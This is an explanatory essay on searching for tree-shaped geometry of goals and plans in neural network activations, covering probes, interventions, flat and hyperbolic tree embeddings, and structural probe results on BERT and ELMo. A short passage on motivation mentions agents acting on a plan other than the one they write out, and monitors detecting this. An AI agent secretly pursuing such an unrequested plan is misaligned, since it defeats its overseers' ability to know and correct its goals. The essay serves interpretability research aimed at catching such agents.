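# Searching for tree-shaped geometry of goals and plans inside neural networks

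## The question and the ideas it rests on

Much of what neural networks process is hierarchical. A sentence breaks into phrases and the phrases into words. A spaniel is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of mammal. A plan splits into subgoals, and the subgoals into single actions. Each hierarchy is a tree in the mathematical sense, a set of items joined by branches that never form a loop. The network itself computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. When a network processes something hierarchical, do its points form the shape of a tree? If they do, could someone work out what an agent is planning from the points alone?

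Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about a 2019 paper, raised the first half of this question for language by asking whether the tree structures of sentences can be reconciled with the vectors that machines use. Some other kinds of structure do appear as shapes in a network's vectors. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from a company that studies the insides of networks, gives the months of the year as an example. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, training pushes a language model to capture that regularity, and its vectors for the months end up in a loop. A tree would be another shape of this kind.

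### Activations, probes and interventions

Most of the networks in the later sections are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that reads text cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for each position in the text, and that vector is called an activation. (In a network that plays a board game, the positions may be squares of the board.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the main pathway through a transformer as a running sum:

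new activation = old activation + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward block is a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. So the activation for "kettle" in a recipe differs from the activation for "kettle" in an insurance claim, and a fact that is easy to find at layer 20 may be absent at layer 2. Researchers therefore tend to search layer by layer.

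A language model uses its final activation to choose the next token. It holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the unembedding vector, and scores each token by how well its unembedding vector lines up with the final activation. The model computes new activations for every text, but its unembedding vectors stay the same after training. This difference matters for the study of hierarchy because an influential account of how language models arrange their concepts rests on unembedding vectors alone. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, object that this account leaves out everything that happens in the model's layers and every concept that takes more than one token to write.

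To find out what activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Wh + b from an activation h, where W and b are learned from labelled examples. Suppose a network controls a kitchen robot, and someone has labelled each moment by whether the robot was busy with the water or with the cup. A researcher can train a probe on half of those moments and test it on the other half. If it labels those correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear map can extract.

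Stanford NLP points out that the researcher wants to know whether the model has learned something, but a probe shows only whether the model encodes it in a way that this probe can extract. A flexible enough probe may also learn the task itself, so that its success is wrongly credited to the network. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, along with a control in which the labels are random. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its score on the real ones is little evidence about the network. Later sections call a rerun with randomly permuted labels or vectors a shuffled control.

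The other main tool is the intervention, a deliberate change to activations made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Removing a direction w from an activation h replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. Patching copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another, and steering adds a vector to an activation. Interventions can test claims about the shape of a representation as well as its content. For example, researchers at Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car rolls about in a valley, and found that the activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line across the curve instead, the picture became garbled or the car jumped abruptly to another position.

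### A tree made of tea

A tree consists of nodes joined by edges so that exactly one path connects any two nodes. One node serves as the root. A node's depth is the number of edges between it and the root, and the tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path that connects them. The running example for everything that follows has seven nodes:

```
make tea
├── boil water
│   ├── fill kettle
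│   └── switch it on
└── prepare cup
    ├── fetch cup
    └── add leaves
```

"Make tea" is the root, at depth 0. The two subgoals are at depth 1 and the four single actions at depth 2. Seven nodes make 21 pairs, and these are some of their tree distances:

| Pair | Tree distance |
|---|---|
| make tea, boil water | 1 |
| fill kettle, switch it on | 2 |
| make tea, add leaves | 2 |
| fill kettle, prepare cup | 3 |
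| switch it on, fetch cup | 4 |

Someone who makes tea in the order of the diagram switches the kettle on and then immediately fetches the cup. These two actions, shown in the last row, are neighbours in time but as far apart as any two items in this tree. A network whose activations encoded only the step number would place them close together, while one whose activations mirrored the tree would place them far apart.

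Distances are convenient to look for because both trees and vectors have them. The full table of 21 distances is also enough to redraw the tree because, as Stanford NLP point out, one need only connect every pair at distance 1. The distances don't show which end of an edge is the parent, but depth does. How closely points in space can reproduce such a table is a mathematical question, which involves Pythagorean embeddings for flat space and hyperbolic geometry for curved space.

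Both the tea example and the shape of its tree have precedents. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2002) opens with a drawing of "make a cup of tea" as a tree of actions, adapted from earlier psychologists. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models small trees to walk through, some with the same seven-node shape, but labelled with shuffled numbers instead of things like the kettle and the cup.

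### Four kinds of tree

Research on neural networks deals with at least four kinds of tree, which differ in what a node is and what a step down means. It is easy to mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another.

| Tree | A node is | One step down leads to | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category taxonomy | a concept | a narrower concept | drink → hot drink → tea |
| Parse tree | a word in a sentence | a word that depends on it | in "fill the blue kettle": fill → kettle → blue |
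| Search tree | a situation | a situation that one more action would bring about | kettle empty → kettle full → kettle on |
| Subgoal tree | a goal or an action | something that serves it | make tea → boil water → fill kettle |

Taxonomies can also be built on "part of" instead of "kind of". Sakata and colleagues use chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. For parse trees, Stanford NLP use the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The chef is out of food, so the tree joins "was" to "chef" and places "store" further from "was", even though the words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively.

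Search trees and subgoal trees are the hardest to tell apart because both belong to planning. The branches of a search tree are alternatives. The agent compares them, follows one path, and never visits most of the rest. In a subgoal tree, the agent has to complete every branch, because each is a part of the goal, such as one of the steps in making tea. The word "subgoal" is also used with both kinds of tree. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot planner that builds a search tree whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges are subgoals, whereas in a subgoal tree the subgoals are the nodes. Showing that a chess network considers several lines of play provides evidence of a search tree, but it doesn't show whether the network has divided "win the game" into anything smaller.

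A tree in a planning agent's activations may also reflect a taxonomy of word meanings rather than the agent's goals and plans. An agent that plans in words will have activations for "kettle" and "cup", and those words are related as kitchen things whether or not the agent is planning to make tea.

Methods for finding one kind of tree may still help with another. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* sets out the view that making coffee has the same sort of part-whole structure as a sentence, with the goal of making coffee governing the subgoals of grinding beans and pouring water. If so, a tool for finding parse trees is a sensible first thing to try on plans, though any findings about plans would need their own evidence.

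Some plans are not trees. If the boiled water is for both tea and a hot-water bottle, "boil water" has two parents, and a tree allows only one. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) rejects tree-shaped plans for this reason. Its agent gathers evidence from many sources and plans with a directed graph without loops, in which several later steps can share one piece of evidence.

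Even where behaviour divides perfectly into goals and subgoals, the system that produces it need not be organised that way. Psychologists argued about this long before language models existed. Many of their models of everyday action had a built-in hierarchy, in which a unit for "make coffee" switched on units for the steps below it. Botvinick and Plaut trained a network with 50 hidden units and no such hierarchy, and it learned to make both coffee and tea without mistakes. It carried the context (which drink, which step, whether the sugar was already in) in a single pattern spread over all its units. *Everyday robotic action* makes the general point that describing an action as hierarchical need not imply anything about how the mind organises it. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, who had built one of the hierarchical models, replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential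 behavior* that flexible behaviour does require explicit goals, arranged in a hierarchy and with causal effects of their own. In artificial networks, at least, researchers can examine the internal organisation directly.

### Three claims

What one might find there comes in three strengths, and loose talk of a network "having a tree inside" runs them together.

1. A probe, or some other method, can decode the tree from the activations.
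2. Distances or angles between activations mirror the tree.
3. The network uses the tree to produce its behaviour.

A tree can be decodable from a set of vectors even when their geometry is not tree-shaped. If each of the seven tea nodes has a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, a probe can tell without error which node the agent is at. Anyone who knows the node can look up its parent, so the tree is perfectly decodable. But every pair of vectors is equally far apart, so "fill kettle" is no nearer to "switch it on" than to "add leaves", and the geometry contains no trace of a tree. A suitable linear map can move these seven vectors into any arrangement, including a tree-like one. So when a researcher learns a map under which distances match a tree, they need to check whether it also works on examples that weren't used to fit it.

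The second can hold without the third. In a network trained on many recipes, activations might mirror the subgoal tree only because steps that serve the same subgoal share vocabulary, as filling a kettle and switching it on both involve kettles. If the network picks each action from a memorised list of steps, removing the tree pattern would not change which action it picks. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that with enough freedom in matching things up, one can find correspondences between an inner structure and an outer one nearly everywhere. Some are coincidence. Others arise because the outer structure happens to resemble a third thing, such as patterns in text, which provides the real explanation. For Williams, a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits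 it in a way that explains the system's success. His example is the rat's place cells, brain cells that fire at particular locations. On several models of route-planning, the rat's brain runs through the links between these cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

The gap between decoding and use appears in real networks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. This second result suggests that the three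 claims are not strictly nested, because a network might use a tree in a form that no simple probe can read.

Only an intervention can establish the third claim, and a tree allows quite specific predictions. If an agent making tea has just filled the kettle and we patch its activation to place it under "prepare cup", the agent should fetch the cup instead of switching on the kettle, and it should still be making tea. Sakata and colleagues apply this kind of test to taxonomies. They edit which parent a concept has and check whether the model's predictions about higher ancestors change or remain unchanged, as the hierarchy requires. Dawes and colleagues use a blunter test, removing the directions their probes identified to see whether the model can still navigate the tree. Barez and colleagues caution that removal can mislead. Performance may survive because the network stores the same information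 twice, or collapse because the removal also took out something else.

### Why look for a shape

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know beforehand what to look for. They don't know this when an agent's goals are in doubt. Some agents do write out their plans. *ReAcTree* (2025) describes one, built on a language model, that expands an explicit tree of subgoals in plain language as it works. But a written plan doesn't help if the network is acting on a different one. Geometry is attractive because a plan to make tea and a plan to do something nobody asked for might have the same kind of shape. If subgoal trees produce a recognisable shape in a network's activations, a researcher could search for that shape first and work out afterwards what the nodes stand for. One proposal would extend the search to whole hierarchies of subagents within a network. How much proof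 this requires depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues note that a monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on decodable information, whether or not the network uses it. Anyone who wants to change the plan, or to be sure the agent will carry it out, needs the third claim.

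## How a tree fits into flat and hyperbolic space

To recognise a tree in a network's activations, we need to know what a tree looks like when its nodes are points. Flat space is the ordinary space of school geometry, with any number of dimensions. Almost no tree can be placed in it so that the straight-line distance between every pair of points equals the tree distance between their nodes.

### Why an exact copy fails

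In the tea tree, "boil water" has three neighbours: "make tea", "fill kettle" and "switch it on". Each neighbour is at distance 1 from "boil water" and distance 2 from the other two neighbours. The four nodes form a star with three leaves.

Suppose four points in flat space had exactly these distances. "Make tea" and "fill kettle" are 2 apart and "boil water" is 1 from both, so "boil water" must be the midpoint of the line between them. It must also be the midpoint between "make tea" and "switch it on", for the same reason. But then "fill kettle" and "switch it on" are both directly opposite "make tea", at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. This argument holds in any number of dimensions. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019), a study of an early transformer for language, uses this proof to show that only trees that never branch, called chains,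 can fit in flat space with their distances exactly preserved.

### Perpendicular steps and squared distance

There is a simple way out, which is to ask for the squared distance to match instead. Give every edge of the tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and put the root at zero. Then place each node at the sum of the edges on its path from the root, each with length 1. The tea tree has six edges, so it needs six coordinates:

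| Node | boil | cup | fill | switch | fetch | leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make tea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boil water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| prepare cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fill kettle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| switch it on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fetch cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| add leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting "fetch cup" from "switch it on" gives (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0). The squares of these entries add up to 4, which is the tree distance. This works for every pair because the path between two nodes at tree distance m consists of m steps of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared straight-line distance between the nodes is m. Coenen and colleagues call such a placement a Pythagorean embedding, and the same method gives one for any tree.

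The table also shows each node's depth, which equals its squared length. The dot product of two nodes (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is the number of edges their paths from the root share, which is the depth of their last common ancestor. It is 1 for "fill kettle" and "switch it on", and 0 for "fill kettle" and "fetch cup".

Another way to describe the same geometry is that each child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a perpendicular step. For example, "fill kettle" is "boil water" plus a step in the "fill" direction, where "boil water" has no component. The two descriptions are equivalent only if all the steps are also perpendicular to each other. If the steps to "fill kettle" and "switch it on" pointed in opposite directions, both would still be perpendicular to "boil water", but the squared distance between the two actions would be 4 instead of 2. The right angle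 between a step and the parent's vector also depends on having the root at zero. Shifting all seven points by the same amount leaves every distance unchanged, but the angle is generally no longer a right angle.

Squaring the distance matters because, as Coenen and colleagues prove, for any power below 2 there is a tree that won't fit. Consider a star with k leaves, all at distance 1 from the centre. In flat space, some pair of leaves must be within √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) of each other, which is barely more than √2 when k is large. The tree distance between those leaves is 2, but raising a number close enough to √2 to a power below 2 gives less than 2. Powers above 2 always work, though Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shape. According to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), this is why it is natural that the probes which recover parse trees fit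 squared distance.

### Saving dimensions with random directions

An exact Pythagorean embedding of a tree with n nodes uses n − 1 dimensions, because each edge takes up its own direction. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

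Coenen and colleagues therefore also consider a tree in which each child sits at its parent's position plus a random step of length about 1. Each step needs only the parent's position and a fresh random direction, so the tree can be built without planning its overall layout. For two nodes at tree distance m in a space of d dimensions, the squared distance between their positions is m on average, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (Their paper prints a different formula for the standard deviation, but this one follows from the normal distribution they assume.) In 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller version of BERT, the standard deviation is about 5 percent of the average, so two nodes at tree distance 4 would typically have a squared distance between 3.8 and 4.2. In six dimensions it would be 58 percent, enough to obscure the tree's structure.

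A large tree has billions of pairs of nodes, and some of their distances will by chance be less accurate than most. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, shows that the number of dimensions needed to get every distance roughly right grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. By one common version of the lemma, about 2,600 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance in a tree of 82,115 nodes within 20 percent of its true value, while an exact copy would need 82,114.

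The coordinates in the table also match the tree without any squaring if one uses city-block distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami (2011), in *Dimension reduction for finite trees in ℓ_1*, proved that any tree can also be represented this way, with a small error, in a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. But rotating all the points can change their city-block distances, though not their straight-line distances, so city-block distance is awkward to use without knowing which axes to choose.

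### How badly ordinary distance fits

In a Pythagorean embedding, the straight-line distance is the square root of the tree distance, so long distances shrink relative to short ones. The usual measure of this mismatch is distortion. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) defines an embedding as having distortion at most D if, after rescaling, every distance between points lies between the tree distance and D times the tree distance. An embedding that preserves every tree distance exactly has distortion 1. In the tea tree, neighbouring nodes sit 1 apart, matching their tree distance, but "switch it on" and "fetch cup" sit 2 apart instead of 4, so the distortion is 2. For any tree, the distortion of a Pythagorean embedding is the square root of the length of the tree's longest path.

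The mathematician Jean Bourgain found a better arrangement that uses the same perpendicular directions. The last edge on a node's path gets length 1, the edge above it √2, the next √3, and so on up to the root. "Fill kettle" then sits √2 along the "boil" direction and 1 along its own. When two nodes are on different branches, the long edges just below the fork separate them, so their distance grows in proportion to the tree distance instead of its square root. The drawback is that a child no longer keeps its parent's exact coordinates, because each one grows slightly at every level. These shifts add up slowly. *(β)-distortion of some infinite graphs* (2015) recounts that for a binary tree, in which every node above the last level has two children, the distortion grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. At depth 20, with about two million nodes, Bourgain's arrangement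 has a distortion below 3, against 6.3 for the Pythagorean one.

Bourgain also proved that no embedding in flat space can beat this rate. Kloeckner (2013), in *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate*, proves this by applying the three-leaf star repeatedly. A node, one of its children and that child's two children form such a star. An embedding with distortion D can't stretch both two-edge paths from the node to these grandchildren by the full factor D, because the grandchildren would then end up too close together, much as in the exact case. It must stretch at least one path by less than D, with a difference proportional to 1/D. Kloeckner keeps the grandchild on that path, does the same under the node's other child, and repeats this on every second level. This leaves a binary tree half as deep with a slightly lower distortion. A tree of depth k allows about log₂ k such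 halvings. Since the distortion can never drop below 1, the original distortion must be at least of the order of √(log k).

This limit hardly matters for trees of realistic size. The leading term of Kloeckner's bound is √(log₂ k) / (2√2), which reaches 1 only at depth 256, and a binary tree that deep has about 10⁷⁷ nodes. Other trees are not much worse than binary ones. Jiří Matoušek proved that every tree with n nodes fits into flat space with a distortion of at most the order of √(log log n). *Finite metric spaces* presents this result alongside Bourgain's.

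All of this assumes many dimensions. With few, distortion quickly becomes large. If a star with n leaves is placed in d dimensions and scaled so that the leaves are at least 2 apart and at most D from the centre, then balls of radius 1 around the leaves don't overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. Comparing volumes gives (D + 1)^d ≥ n. With 10,000 leaves, the distortion is therefore at least 99 in a plane, but the lower bound is only 1.5 in ten dimensions. Babilon and colleagues found a way to draw any n-node tree in the plane with a distortion of the order of √n. No method can do better than this for every tree, because the star needs a distortion of that order.

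### The Poincaré disc

Hyperbolic space provides the missing room without extra dimensions. It is easiest to picture as the Poincaré disc, the inside of a circle of radius 1 with an unusual rule for distance:

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) )

Here ‖x‖ is the ordinary distance of x from the centre, and arcosh, the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, grows like a logarithm. As a point approaches the rim, its factor in the denominator shrinks towards zero and its distance from any fixed point grows without limit.

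Suppose two points are equally far from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The direct route between them can be compared with the route through the centre:

| Ordinary distance from centre | Hyperbolic route via centre | Hyperbolic direct route | Direct as share of via centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.68 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 5.89 | 5.20 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 10.59 | 9.89 | 93% |
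| 0.999 | 15.20 | 14.51 | 95% |

In flat space the share would be 71 percent in every row. In the disc, the direct route always saves about 0.69, which becomes a smaller part of the total distance as the points move outward. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) compare this with siblings in a tree, where the shortest path runs through the parent, in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*. The comparison also holds for narrow angles if the points are far enough out. For two directions 10 degrees apart, the saving settles at about 4.9, according to a formula in *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks.

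The disc also has room for many branches. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) gives the circumference of a circle of hyperbolic radius r as 2π sinh r. At radius 10 this is about 69,000, compared with 63 for a flat circle. Each extra unit of radius multiplies it by about 2.7, much as each extra level of a binary tree doubles the number of nodes. In flat space with a fixed number of dimensions, the room grows only as a power of the radius. *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) notes that Bourgain's theorem implies that every copy of the whole hyperbolic plane in flat space has infinite distortion, even with unlimited dimensions.

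But a small region around the centre is almost flat. Alvarado points out that a network whose points all stay there is using a nearly Euclidean space, whatever curvature its designers chose. So scale affects the geometry in hyperbolic space, unlike in flat space.

### Sarkar's construction and its cost

In 2011 Rik Sarkar published a method for placing any tree in the disc with a distortion as close to 1 as one likes. De Sa and colleagues describe the steps:

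1. Choose a hyperbolic length τ for every edge.
2. Put the root at the centre and spread its children evenly around a circle of hyperbolic radius τ.
3. Pick a node whose children have no positions yet. Reflect the disc so that this node moves to the centre. The reflection preserves all hyperbolic distances.
4. Spread the children around the circle of radius τ, leaving one evenly spaced slot for the parent, which already has a position.
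5. Reflect everything back, and repeat from step 3 until every node has a place.

In the tea tree, "boil water" and "prepare cup" go on opposite sides of "make tea". Around "boil water", its parent and its two actions lie 120 degrees apart. Every edge has exactly the length τ. Only longer distances are slightly too short, because each turn at a node allows a small shortcut. A larger τ makes these shortcuts smaller relative to the distances.

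De Sa and colleagues guarantee a distortion of at most 1 + ε by setting the edge length to τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2g/π), where g is the largest number of neighbours any node has. In the tea tree g is 3, so the formula gives edges about 14.2 long for a distortion of at most 1.1. That length works for any tree with this much branching, and a tree this small could achieve the same distortion with far shorter edges. With edges of 14.2, the four actions lie within a trillionth of the rim. Recording their distance from the rim requires about 40 binary digits, and an ordinary 32-bit number would round their distance from the centre to exactly 1, which is outside the space.

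In general, expressing a distance of d takes about d bits in hyperbolic space and about log d bits in flat space. The number of bits needed to embed a tree in hyperbolic space grows in proportion to the tree's longest path, but only with the logarithm of the number of branches at a node. De Sa and colleagues prove that for some trees no construction can avoid this growth. Bushy, shallow trees therefore need fewer bits than trees with long paths. A subgoal tree a few levels deep would need few bits, while a search tree that follows long lines of play would need many.

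### The WordNet comparison

Much of the enthusiasm for hyperbolic space in machine learning goes back to an experiment by Nickel and Kiela. They took 82,115 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and 743,241 pairs in which one noun is a kind of the other, counting distant ancestors as well as parents. They started every noun near the centre and trained the positions, rather than constructing them by rule, so that related nouns ended up close together. They did this once in hyperbolic space and once in flat space.

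The main score, mean average precision, measures how consistently a noun's true relatives are its nearest points. A score of 100 percent means they always are. With five dimensions, the hyperbolic version scored 82 percent and the flat version scored 2 percent. With 200 dimensions, the hyperbolic version scored 87 percent and the flat version 17 percent.

Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with the released code and got a very different result for flat space:

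| Mean average precision, % | 5 dimensions | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, original | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Flat, rerun | 2.7 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Hyperbolic, original | 82.3 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Hyperbolic, rerun | 85.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

In the rerun, flat space did just as badly at 5 and 20 dimensions, but it matched hyperbolic space at 50 and beat it at 200. The original flat scores were probably low because of a limit on distance from the centre. Points in the Poincaré ball, the disc's higher-dimensional version, have to stay within 1 of the centre, and Bansal and Benton suspected that the original flat embeddings had been held to the same limit. When they imposed it, the flat score at 200 dimensions dropped to 12.5 percent. At 100 dimensions, loosening the limit from 1 to 5 restored the full score. Nickel and Kiela had confirmed that a form of regularisation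 was responsible, without giving details.

Bansal and Benton tested only how well the positions reproduce relations used in training. Nickel and Kiela had also tested relations they held back from training, and hyperbolic space also scored higher on those at 200 dimensions, with 86 percent to flat space's 49 percent. The same limit may have lowered flat space's score, but Bansal and Benton didn't rerun that test.

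An exact Pythagorean embedding of WordNet's 82,115 nouns needs 82,114 dimensions. The score is much less demanding because it depends only on which points are nearest, not on how far apart they are, so the 50-dimensional result doesn't show that flat space copies WordNet's distances. On the same score, De Sa and colleagues reached 98.9 percent in two hyperbolic dimensions with a version of Sarkar's construction, using almost 500 bits per coordinate. Using ten dimensions reduced that to 32 bits.

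### What this means for language models

Hyperbolic space therefore helps most when dimensions are scarce, and language models have thousands. A single tree may get only a small share of them, because the same activations also carry much other information. Coenen and colleagues, for instance, found signs that BERT keeps word meanings and syntax in separate sets of directions. But a small share may be plenty if a few dozen flat dimensions are enough to keep each of WordNet's nouns near its relatives. Placing each child at its parent plus a perpendicular step also suits a transformer, which builds its activations by adding vectors. Coenen and colleagues accordingly suggest Pythagorean embeddings as an alternative to methods that need hyperbolic geometry.

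*Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models built to use curved space, still credits Nickel and Kiela with showing that two hyperbolic dimensions beat 200 flat ones on WordNet. But the original WordNet table starts at five dimensions, and a rerun did not reproduce its flat-space results.

Unlike ordinary language models, the models in that survey were designed to use hyperbolic space. Some move vectors in and out of it between layers, some add hyperbolic parts to an existing model, and others do all their computing in it. A curved tree inside such a model therefore wouldn't show that ordinary training produces one. Even in these models, the tree-like pattern doesn't always come from curvature. Alvarado describes experiments with networks that match images to captions, whose designers had combined hyperbolic space with a training objective that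 rewards placing general items above specific ones. Flat networks trained with the same objective got similar scores and spread their points over similar distances from the centre.

Nobody imposes a tree geometry on an ordinary language model, so researchers have to measure the shape of its activations. They have done this with probes that fit squared or hyperbolic distances between activations to the distances in known trees, and with delta, a score for how tree-like a set of distances is.

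## Recovering parse trees with structural probes

The most thoroughly tested method for finding a tree in a network's activations comes from the study of grammar. Linguists have drawn parse trees by hand for tens of thousands of sentences, so researchers know in advance which distances between words to look for. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used the parse trees of newspaper sentences to examine BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and ELMo, an older network that reads each sentence in both directions. Neither network had received parse trees in training.

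### From activations to a tree

A structural probe starts with one activation for each word, all from the same layer. (Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average their activations.) Much of what these vectors contain has nothing to do with grammar, so the probe multiplies each one by a matrix B, which can stretch the useful directions and shrink or discard the rest. The predicted distance between two words is the squared straight-line distance between their transformed vectors:

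predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts only B, and the same B has to work for every sentence. For a sentence of n words, the loss is the sum of |tree distance − predicted distance| over all pairs of words, divided by n² so that long sentences don't dominate. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than plain ones, as expected if the words form something like a Pythagorean embedding.

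The next step turns the predicted distances into a tree. The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. To find it, a program can join the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that would close a loop. In "fill the blue kettle", "kettle" depends on "fill", while "the" and "blue" depend on "kettle". Suppose a probe made these predictions:

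| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| blue, kettle | 1 | 0.8 |
| the, kettle | 1 | 1.1 |
| fill, kettle | 1 | 1.3 |
| the, blue | 2 | 1.6 |
| fill, the | 2 | 2.1 |
| fill, blue | 2 | 2.4 |

The top three pairs connect all four words, so the program stops. It has found the right tree, with a UUAS of 100 percent, although every predicted distance is slightly off. Joining each word to the next would have recovered only one of the three edges, the one between "blue" and "kettle".

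UUAS depends only on which edges are in the predicted tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore also report a rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if the probe orders all pairs of words correctly from nearest to farthest.

Neither score measures edge direction. To recover it, Hewitt and Manning train a separate depth probe with its own matrix, so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² of each transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree. The word with the shortest transformed vector should then be the root, and the word with the longer vector in any connected pair should be the child.

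### The scores of 2019

Hewitt and Manning's results come from networks that are now several generations old, but later work still measures itself against them:

| Source of the distances | UUAS, % | Distance correlation | Roots found by depth probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
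| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The chain, which joins each word to the next, scores 48.9 percent because nearly half of the edges in these parse trees link neighbouring words. Closeness in the sentence can't account for the 82.5 percent scored by the probe on BERT-large, because even if the probe recovered all of those edges, it would also have to recover about two-thirds of the edges between words that aren't neighbours.

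The untrained layer is a stronger baseline. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but random weights, so it mixes information from surrounding words without having learned anything about language. The trees the probe finds there are mostly simple variations on the chain. ELMo's trained layer scores 17 points higher, and this difference is the table's cleanest estimate of what training contributes.

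The trees also fit in a small subspace of the activations. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but Hewitt and Manning found that letting B output more than 64 or 128 did not improve scores.

Distances like these could help explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", "are" has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is right next to it. In the parse tree, "are" is closer to "keys" than to "cabinet". Hewitt and Manning suggest that a model with this geometry could pick out the subject as the closest noun in the tree.

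### Trying a curved space

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the flat-space distance in Hewitt and Manning's probe with distance in the Poincaré ball. The new probe linearly maps each activation to 64 dimensions, moves the result into the ball, and applies a second matrix there. The second matrix is redundant in theory but keeps training stable. The probe then fits squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances.

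On layer 16 of BERT-large, the curved probe reached a UUAS of 85.9 percent, against 81.7 for the flat probe. Its advantage was larger for long sentences and for kinds of edges that tend to span many words. The curved probe scored slightly lower than the flat one on ELMo's context-free word vectors (25.8 percent against 26.8), and also lower on vectors that encode only word order (45.7 against 48.9). Chen and colleagues conclude that their probe is more sensitive to syntax already in the vectors, rather than simply a better parser.

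They claim only that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be Euclidean. In support of this, the curved probe's score fell to the flat probe's as they reduced the curvature to zero. Their depth results, however, show that a better score needn't come from curvature. The step that moves vectors into the ball multiplies every distance from the centre by 2. A depth probe uses only these distances, so the curved and flat versions can make exactly the same predictions. Yet on BERT-base the curved version found the root in 91.3 percent of sentences, against 88.0 percent for the flat one. That gain must come from some other difference, such as the details of training, which may also have contributed to the gain in UUAS.

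A very different geometry also beats the flat probe. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but changed the formula for squared distance to

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

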